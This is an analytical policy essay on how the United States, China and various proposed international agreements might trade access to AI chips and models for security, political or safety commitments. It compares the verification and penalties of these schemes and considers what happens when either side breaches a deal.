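Giving American companies two-thirds of Qatar's chips is a sensible precaution. The American government can order Microsoft or Google to cut off a customer in Doha, but it would have to persuade a Qatari company to do the same. The Qatari company's chips are also harder to take back, so the American government can mainly threaten to stop later shipments. That threat is real while the company still wants newer chips, but it weakens once the 2028 allocation has arrived.

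It is less certain that the United States would carry out the threat. In the aid programmes, the provider saved money by stopping payments. Here, the provider's companies earn tens of billions of dollars from the benefit, and the recipient's government has promised to invest in the provider's economy, so withdrawing the offer would be expensive. The World Bank found it hard to withhold loans when a few contractors wanted the money released, and Nvidia is a much larger interest than those contractors.

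### The exports programme and Pax Silica

In July 2025 Trump also ordered the creation of an American AI Exports Program, alongside what Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes as a plan to maintain American leadership in AI. The idea was to sell whole packages, from chips to finished applications, so that a foreign ministry could buy everything from one American group. (It is now the American SI Exports Program, because in September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

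By July 2026 companies had submitted 78 applications to the US AI Export Program, three times what officials expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 groups on 16 November. American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The chosen groups get faster export reviews, diplomatic support and priority when they seek federal finance. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering a full package.

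Most of these advantages go to the American seller. The buyer gets a simpler purchase and perhaps cheaper credit, and in return it builds its public services on American technology. That creates a political tie, because switching suppliers later would be slow and costly. Any large computing contract creates a similar tie, however, and the programme does not appear to require new laws or inspections from the buyer's government.

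Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. If a company would have sold to Kenya without help, the government spends diplomatic effort and credit on the sale and gets nothing from Kenya in return. Asking for more would require negotiators, and officials quoted by IANS warned that the Commerce and State departments were already short of staff. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had predicted in 2025 that a policy of separate deals would leave the government with dozens of negotiations it could not handle, leading to either lopsided bargains or a backlog.

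The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a group focused on the supply of minerals, chips, energy and other things needed to make and run AI. A caption in Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds chip race* (2026) describes its founding declaration as an economic security agreement that creates a new group of partners. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined early in 2026. Members say they will protect sensitive technology and rely less on suppliers that could cut them off, mostly China. Unlike CoCom, the Cold War committee on exports to the Soviet bloc, the group has no agreed list of goods that members must refuse to sell.

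The benefits of membership are still modest. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the State Department started a programme in August 2026 to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies. By November, Al-Monitor was reporting closer cooperation between the United States, Israel, the UAE and Qatar. But that month the Commerce Department put Singapore, a member, on a list of five countries with a high risk of chip smuggling. A government that joined to secure its chip supply might reasonably conclude that it had misunderstood what membership offered.

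### Restricted models and the White House Accord

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. Only selected organisations received access, so that they could secure their own software, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts. Such access would be valuable to an allied government, whose agencies could find the flaws in their systems before attackers did.

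Britain has at least had access to models for testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute has long tested models through voluntary arrangements with developers, who get expert evaluation in return. This looks more like an exchange of services than a reward for adopting safety rules, and it does not seem to have depended on any British promise about chips or regulation. The company also decides whether to grant access, and it may have no interest in using that access as a diplomatic tool.

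The most prominent American safety commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, offers foreign governments no access, money or role in its audits, as Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump signed the two-page text on 29 September 2026 with executives from Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta). It says companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

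Gan, who modelled the race between laboratories, expects the accord to do little to slow it, because each company gains as much from moving faster as before. The audits could still reduce the danger by getting laboratories to put more effort into safety. In the model, making every laboratory devote a quarter of its compute to safety cuts the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent to 53.6 percent, while a common limit on the pace of research cuts it to 4.1 percent.

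The accord also makes it awkward for the United States to demand safety laws abroad. An American negotiator who asked Qatar to pass a law requiring independent audits of large models would be asking for more than US law requires of OpenAI. Biden's negotiators would have had a similar problem, since Congress had passed no such law then either.

### What China offers

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China*. Just Security noted that China was presenting itself as a champion of shared technology, in deliberate contrast with American export controls. For a year, no country formally announced that it would join. The 29 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization signed on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization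 founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

The organisation's stated aims are international cooperation and AI governance, and China has not announced any rule that members must adopt to benefit. The main concrete promise so far is the 5,000 training places. If about 130 developing countries shared them equally over the five years, each would get seven or eight a year. That could help a small ministry, but it would hardly persuade a government to give up anything valuable.

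China's open-weight models are a much bigger benefit. Developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of strong models, often under licences that let anyone use or change them. A university in Nairobi can download one without signing an agreement. Users with the weights can remove a model's safety training, and the Chinese government could not make the university keep it. Publishing the weights therefore gives China almost no control over users, though it may still bring China goodwill, customers for its cloud companies and some influence over which standards engineers learn.

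In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an API. Technology already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

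Such a law would for the first time let China choose which countries run its best closed models on their own machines, and ask for something in return. But the draft places few limits on free models, so for now a state that refuses American terms can still get a good model from China.

American chips are much harder to replace, because Huawei makes so few. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei chips by 2026, but withdrew the remarks within about a day, after they drew attention in Washington. Malaysia hosts far more American computing power than those Huawei chips would provide, so it had little reason to risk a dispute with Washington. The Gulf states also accepted American conditions, although Chinese suppliers would have asked for less.

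China's offer therefore weakens the conditions the US attaches to its models more than those it attaches to its chips. Chinese lending also partly weakened the World Bank's conditions, though the Bank could still insist on them when a borrower needed something only the Bank could provide. Many countries can take both offers, since nothing announced so far requires members of the Shanghai organisation to refuse Nvidia's products.

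| Offer | Chip security and diversion | Political alignment | Safety of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Rules on who may use the technology | Removal of Chinese equipment | General commitment to responsible AI |
| Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Caps, and security standards for trusted companies | Higher cap for a government agreement | None, though it protected weights from theft |
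| Gulf chip deals, 2025–26 | Access controls, customer checks and monitoring | Investment in the United States | None announced |
| American exports programme | Ordinary export licensing | Purchase of American technology | None announced |
| Pax Silica | Protection of sensitive technology | Less reliance on China | None announced |
| Chinese models and training | None announced | Goodwill towards Chinese leadership on AI | None announced |

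### Smuggling and the threat to cut off supply

Malaysia has changed its rules under American pressure, although it got no special offer. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export or transship American AI chips, soon after reports that the United States planned to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Earlier that year, Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that probably contained Nvidia chips. Both governments had a large data-centre industry to protect.

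These steps did not satisfy the United States. On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that took effect four days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company headquartered in the United States. The bureau cites a higher than normal risk of diversion. Brazil had joined the Shanghai organisation four months earlier, but nothing in the rule indicates that this was the reason for its inclusion.

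The rule also restricts remote rental of chips, which customs checks could not prevent. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet instead of smuggling it out. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence if they use American chips to supply a large amount of computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. Centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The bureau implies that some earlier rentals were illegal, which Morrison Foerster considers open to dispute.

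The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The Commerce Department, which contains the bureau, was announcing its 33 export packages at almost the same time. Other governments could reasonably wonder whether the United States mainly wanted to sell chips or to restrict them.

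The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the American export system. Malaysia was already responding three days before the rule came out. On 12 November its government said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (박지은, 2026). Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the American restrictions to reduce demand for AI computing across the region.

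The timing suggests that fear of losing chips influenced Malaysia more than any reward did, much as Miller found for American threats over nuclear technology. But Malaysia has so far changed its rules only on paper, as Kenya did when it freed its grain market. The American government evidently did not think the 2025 permits had stopped the smuggling.

Direct evidence on smuggling is also discouraging. Epoch AI's estimate of hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips covers the period to the end of 2025, well after G42 changed course and several months after Malaysia introduced its permits. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports that Nvidia made $12 billion in chip deals with the company Megaspeed and that some of the chips may have gone to China. There are no comparable estimates for individual countries before and after they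 accepted American conditions, so the conditions may have reduced smuggling in the Gulf while traders moved elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that pressure on Southeast Asia would probably push smugglers towards India or Latin America, and the inclusion of Brazil suggests that officials share this worry.

American policy towards China has made it harder to justify asking Malaysia to stop chip shipments there. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25 percent of the revenue. Licensing lets the American government choose the buyers, which it cannot do when chips are smuggled. Even so, a Malaysian trader could fairly ask why stopping a shipment to China was vital to security if the United States would allow a similar one for a share of the revenue.

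## Proposals to trade AI benefits for safety commitments

Under the chip deals struck since 2024, buyers agree to guard hardware and keep away from Chinese suppliers. Several researchers, and the head of one leading AI company, have proposed deals that would require more, such as laws on dangerous models, inspections of data centres or an end to very large training runs. No government has adopted any of these proposals. Most of them give the provider good ways to punish a recipient that cheats, but give the recipient much less recourse if the provider cheats. It is also hard to find anything to offer that China would accept in return for such commitments.

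### Three designs built around chips

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group open to most states that accept three commitments. Each member would regulate frontier AI at home. The members that gain most from AI would share the benefits with the rest, especially poorer countries. All members would work together to stop non-members from building or acquiring high-risk models, mainly by controlling exports of chips, cloud computing and dangerous weights.

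The benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulating, and the export controls would stop companies from escaping the rules by moving to a country without any. Barrett thought the ozone treaty needed the same combination of payment and exclusion.

The regulation would require developers to test new frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Each state could treat models without those abilities as it liked. Governments would monitor the largest users of cloud computing to find the developers worth watching.

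O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly, so under this proposal the body would write standards for governments to put into national law. Its experts could inspect members, and members could review one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Powerful members would also use their intelligence services to check compliance. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier chips and models.

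Recipients would choose their benefits from a list that includes cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training and cash. O'Keefe warns against benefits that a state could keep after breaking the agreement and use to build what the agreement forbids. Chips and model weights are examples.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes building on existing export controls. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check whether countries followed them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the few countries that make the best AI chips would export large numbers only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Those countries would gain permission to buy the chips but would still pay full price. A country that lost its permission could earn it back.

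Belfield expects the threat of losing supply to last, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months. The agreement would also not affect most trade, since it covers fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips.

Manufacturers would first give each advanced chip an identity number and report its sales to a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, would be enough to start. Auditors would then make random checks, and the last registered holder would be responsible for any missing chip.

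Later chips could also help prove their location. A regulator's computer would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 200 kilometres away. If a smuggler had moved it from Frankfurt to Shanghai, the reply would arrive too late.

Under a more ambitious design, a chip would slow down or stop working unless it kept receiving a signed certificate from outside. Chips in a foreign data centre would then be a revocable benefit. O'Keefe cautions that nobody yet knows how well such mechanisms would hold up against a determined government.

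Belfield wrote before the Gulf chip deals of 2025–26, which provide, without safety conditions, the benefit that the Secure Chips Agreement would offer. A later administration could still attach such conditions to the next generation of chips, but buyers would see them as a new requirement for access they already had.

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects artificial superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using today's AI.

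The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Owners would have to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. If each H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, while a thousand would take a month. Members would also restrict research into better training methods, which is much harder to check than the location of chips.

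Scher and colleagues expect most states to join because of American and Chinese influence. Reluctant states could get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and help with their security. If that didn't persuade them, they might face economic sanctions.

| Design | Benefit | Commitment | Verification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Model access, computing capacity, training or cash | Regulation of dangerous models; export controls on non-members | Inspections, peer reviews and intelligence | Expulsion and loss of frontier chips and models |
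| Secure Chips Agreement | Permission to buy many advanced chips | Frontier regulation to an agency's standards; chip tracking | Chip registry, audits and features on the chips | No more advanced chips until the state complies |
| MIRI draft | Security help and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | No training above a limit; restrictions on research | Chip tracking, inspectors and intelligence | Economic sanctions |

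Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has sketched a more openly political version. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead in AI and then offer its benefits to a widening group of countries that support the coalition's strategy. Under this plan, even the coalition's adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain than by competing. In June 2026 he returned to the idea of a coalition that grows by making membership attractive and exclusion disadvantageous. By then he saw the case for acting as more urgent, because he expected serious biological risks to follow the hacking risks of models like Claude Mythos.

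Unlike Chips for Peace, the coalition asks states for political support rather than safety rules. A state could support the democracies against China and still have no rules on dangerous models, as the Gulf chip deals have shown. If a government can get the benefits through political loyalty alone, it has little reason to add safety rules that its own companies dislike.

### How much of a model to hand over

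A provider that shares a model can limit what the model does, how the recipient uses it and how long the access lasts. Limits that give the provider continuing power over the recipient damage trust more than limits that take effect once, when the provider hands the model over.

A narrow model that reads X-rays or forecasts floods can do little harm if misused, and it is easier to test than a general one. The provider can therefore give away the weights, and the recipient's hospitals can keep using the model even if the deal collapses. But few governments would give up much in exchange for narrow tools.

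Sharing an older general model protects the provider's lead but doesn't necessarily prevent misuse, because a model that could help make a weapon last year can still do so. Free models are only about four months behind the best ones, so a year-old model would be worth little to the recipient unless it belonged to a class that developers keep off the market.

The provider can keep tighter control by running the model on its own computers. It can then filter dangerous requests and answers, and the recipient can't remove the model's safety training. But legitimate work sometimes looks dangerous. A cybersecurity agency looking for flaws in its own power grid asks much the same questions as an attacker would, and it may not want a foreign company to decide which answers it gets.

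A provider that monitors a shared model for misuse by reading every request in real time may learn about the recipient government's budget, police investigations and negotiating positions. Periodic audits by an agreed third party would reveal less, though they would also find misuse later. A government that suspects espionage could keep the model away from its sensitive work, but it would then lose much of the benefit.

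Limits on speed are easier to accept. A country allowed to run 5,000 copies of a model at once could support a fair-sized civil service, but not a research programme that needed half a million copies running continuously. The recipient would mainly worry that the provider might quietly lower the limit during a dispute. An agreed minimum, with automatic compensation if the provider provides less, would help.

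The provider can apply a similar limit to chips. Belfield suggests restricting how fast exported chips can pass data to one another, which would let them run existing models but make it hard to link them into a large training cluster. A country could then have the hardware within its borders without the provider needing to monitor every request.

The provider's strongest protection is its ability to cut off access, which is also what the recipient has most reason to fear. To limit the damage from a cutoff, a provider could hand over an older or narrow model permanently and offer a better one on its own servers for as long as the recipient complied. After a breach, the recipient would lose quality and speed, but its clinics would still have a working system. That might make the provider more willing to withdraw the better model. The World Bank kept paying partly because stopping would have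 hurt poor people, and a provider would face the same problem if withdrawal meant shutting down hospitals.

### What anyone could offer China

Model access would mean little to China, and the size of the possible loss suggests that aid would not be enough either. If Chinese leaders thought that giving up their frontier programme would cost 1 percent of national income, the loss would be roughly $190 billion a year, close to what all rich countries combined gave in foreign aid in 2024. It is much harder to put a monetary value on losing the programme's military uses and the chance of a decisive lead.

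Advanced chips would be worth more, but they would give China the equipment it needs for the training runs that the provider wants it to forgo. Anthropic argues that the democracies lead largely because of American chips and should not make it easier for China to catch up. The company would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but its argument doesn't depend on that. Gan's model also suggests that a pause would be harder to maintain if the follower had as much compute as the leader.

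China may not want the chips that the United States is willing to sell. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that there had been a "paucity of orders" as China built its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right on both points, China is accepting weaker hardware for now to depend less on the United States, so an offer that increased its dependence would be less attractive to it.

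The United States could also offer China security benefits. It could share defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, or promise not to build certain offensive systems and let China verify that it has kept the promise. Defensive tools are sensible to give a rival as long as they don't reveal much about how to attack, but they seem a small reward for limiting frontier AI.

Limits on the United States itself would be a much larger concession, and MIRI's draft relies on them. China would stop large training runs because the United States stopped too, and both would sit on the council that governed the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. They think it should, because if it paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, another country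 might catch up in a couple of years.

Other researchers, including Miles Brundage, have proposed that countries develop AI jointly, and some versions would put American and Chinese scientists in one laboratory. This would appeal to China because its scientists would already have the results, so it would not need to trust an American promise to share them later. This arrangement would address the commitment problem better than a subsidy.

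But a joint laboratory would create other problems. Both governments would have to close or strictly limit their national programmes, and each would suspect the other of keeping a secret one. Scientists who went home after a quarrel would take the laboratory's methods with them. Pooling talent and compute might also bring superintelligence sooner. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project because no one knows how to make superintelligence safe. Belfield proposes starting with a project for the United States and its allies and leaving agreements with adversaries to the last stage.

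### Amodei's pacing plan and the talks with China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing AI development so that safety work could keep up. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

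The American lead limits the second step. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the argument that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. A seven-month lead would allow a slowdown of at most seven months, and selling chips to China would shorten that lead. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Under those terms, the United States would mainly have its own restraint to offer in exchange.

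Bauschard objects that a large American lead might be dangerous. Chinese leaders who saw the gap widening could decide to act against Taiwan or American AI companies before it was too late. This suggests that a government pursuing a lead needs to give its rival some reassurance about how it will use that lead, though it doesn't show that the United States should share its chips.

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the dialogue would meet by November. President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the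 American lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the US and China would also use the dialogue to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

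Neither government has announced a limit on AI training or offered a benefit conditional on one. The steps they have agreed on are useful to both countries even if they remain rivals, because neither wants the other to mistake an AI accident for an attack. The think tank IFP wants the two governments to use their dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. This would modestly extend their current work, and it would at least let them test whether verification works before either gives up anything important.

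### What recipients object to

Many governments would be wary of even generous offers of this kind because they fear depending on a foreign supplier. To address this, O'Keefe proposes letting recipients say what they want, including cash and help building their own capacity, and involving them in designing the agreement from the start. Cash and trained engineers do reduce dependence. But O'Keefe also wants benefits that a state can't use against the agreement after leaving it, and the most valuable sources of independence, such as chips and model weights, don't meet that condition.

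Critics also object that the leading states would write rules for everyone else. The Toda Peace Institute, criticising Amodei's coalition, argues that if AI carries risks this large, one group of democracies can't govern it alone. It wants the United Nations to start work on verification and the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to play a central part in setting standards. A body with broader legitimacy would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

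Belfield expects critics to object that the Secure Chips Agreement, like the NPT, divides the world into states that are allowed a dangerous technology and states that aren't. The reply is that export controls already divide countries, and that the agreement would give excluded ones a clear way to qualify. This is a fair answer to a country that can't buy chips now, but it won't persuade Saudi Arabia or the UAE, which Belfield named as likely objectors in 2024 and which have since obtained advanced chips without having to regulate frontier AI.

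MIRI's draft would concentrate power even more, in a council that starts with only two members. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can adapt the rules quickly and that it reflects who controls AI. They would let the council add states with significant power or leverage over AI, which still leaves out most of the world. The ozone fund gave developing countries half the seats on its committee and a veto over spending. An AI agreement could give them the same say over benefits while leaving the technical limits to a smaller group.

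Recipients could also ask why they should accept safety rules in exchange for something that companies are eager to sell them. Prices may fall, free models are improving, and Nvidia would seek customers in Nairobi even without a treaty. O'Keefe replies that AI tends towards winner-take-all outcomes, so the first countries to develop it could take an outsized share of the gains and make it harder for others to catch up. Cheap access to a chatbot would not give a country's workers a share of the profits if AI replaced them.

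The market is also less likely to supply restricted models like Claude Mythos Preview, so the provider can offer something that other states can't readily buy, at least for a few months. The objection seems right for ordinary models, and a provider that wants real concessions will probably have to offer money, restricted models or influence.

### Chips for Peace after a breach

Suppose a middle-income country joins Chips for Peace. It passes a licensing law, gets cheap access to American models and installs 50,000 H100-equivalents to run them. In the third year, its government secretly lets a national company use the chips to train a forbidden model. At the rate assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 58 days.

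The inspectors therefore have less than two months to notice. Peer reviews like those of the Financial Action Task Force come years apart, and the local regulator works for the government that is cheating. If Microsoft or Google operates the data centre, its engineers could see the unusual workload and stop it. If the national company operates it, other states would have to rely on foreign intelligence or monitoring built into the chips to discover the cheating.

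Once the other members discover that a country has trained a prohibited model, they can end its access to shared models within a day and refuse it new chips. That is a serious loss, but it doesn't remove the prohibited model, which someone may already have copied to another country. The country also keeps its existing chips, which will soon be too old to compete with the best but may become more dangerous as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, after two years a cluster of 50,000 chips could train a model that would once have required 200,000.

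Expulsion may also be too harsh for members to use. In the earlier model, with no outside option, the minimum annual benefit needed to sustain compliance was 32.2 when the provider withheld it after one in ten detected breaches. Suppose that an expelled recipient loses a further 20 a year because it can no longer buy chips at any price, but members are willing to expel it after only one in twenty. The minimum benefit rises to 34.4 because the larger penalty doesn't fully make up for being used half as often. Members could instead start with slower access or a delay in the next shipment, which they would be more likely to impose on a friendly country whose customs service had missed some smuggled chips.

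The provider could also cheat while the recipient complies. A new American administration might end the cheap access in the third year, or say it will continue only if the country also removes Huawei equipment from its phone network. The recipient could respond by repealing its licensing law and no longer checking exports. That threat might worry the United States if the country were a major trading hub, but would matter little if it had few chips and no AI developers.

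The recipient could appeal to the other members. O'Keefe suggests that they might want procedures to restrain the most powerful members, and allies in Europe and Asia control vital parts of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands could in theory withhold chipmaking machines until the United States resumed sharing benefits, but it is hard to imagine a Dutch government doing so to restore a distant country's subscription to an AI model. The members also could not expel the United States without losing most of the benefits of membership.

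The promise to regulate has the same weakness, because a small member could not penalise the United States if it let its own companies ignore the safety rules, perhaps to stay ahead of China. O'Keefe recognises that governments may be lenient with their national champions and may regulate their own military projects even less strictly than they regulate private companies.

Reputation would provide some restraint. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies an agreement between NATO members and China, and assumes that no party can switch off another's computers. Each party's main reason to comply would then be the damage a violation would do to its reputation. Finke notes that a good reputation is most valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states without it, which is uncertain. A provider with a decisive lead might have little need for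 its former partners.

Finke also recommends letting a member withdraw on four months' notice, because that is about the fastest a company has built a frontier data centre. Four months would give rivals a chance to respond to one another, but it would be far too short for a country that had to replace the software in every hospital. An agreement with recipients should therefore probably require longer notice for ending benefits than for lifting limits on training.

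The recipient would be safer still if it received several years of benefits in advance, held the model weights, or owned chips that nobody could switch off. But a recipient that cheated could keep all of these. Chips for Peace resolves this conflict mostly in the provider's favour. Money in escrow largely avoids the conflict, as does anything useful but harmless, such as clinics, trained staff or a permanent licence for a narrow model.

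Shared control of chips could protect both sides in a deal between great powers. Finke describes proposals in which each member would hold a key to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt their development by withholding it. If the United States broke the agreement, China could stop American training runs, and vice versa. The United States would have to trust the hardware and accept that a false accusation could shut down its industry. The United States seems very unlikely to give that power to a small country receiving AI benefits in return for customs inspections.
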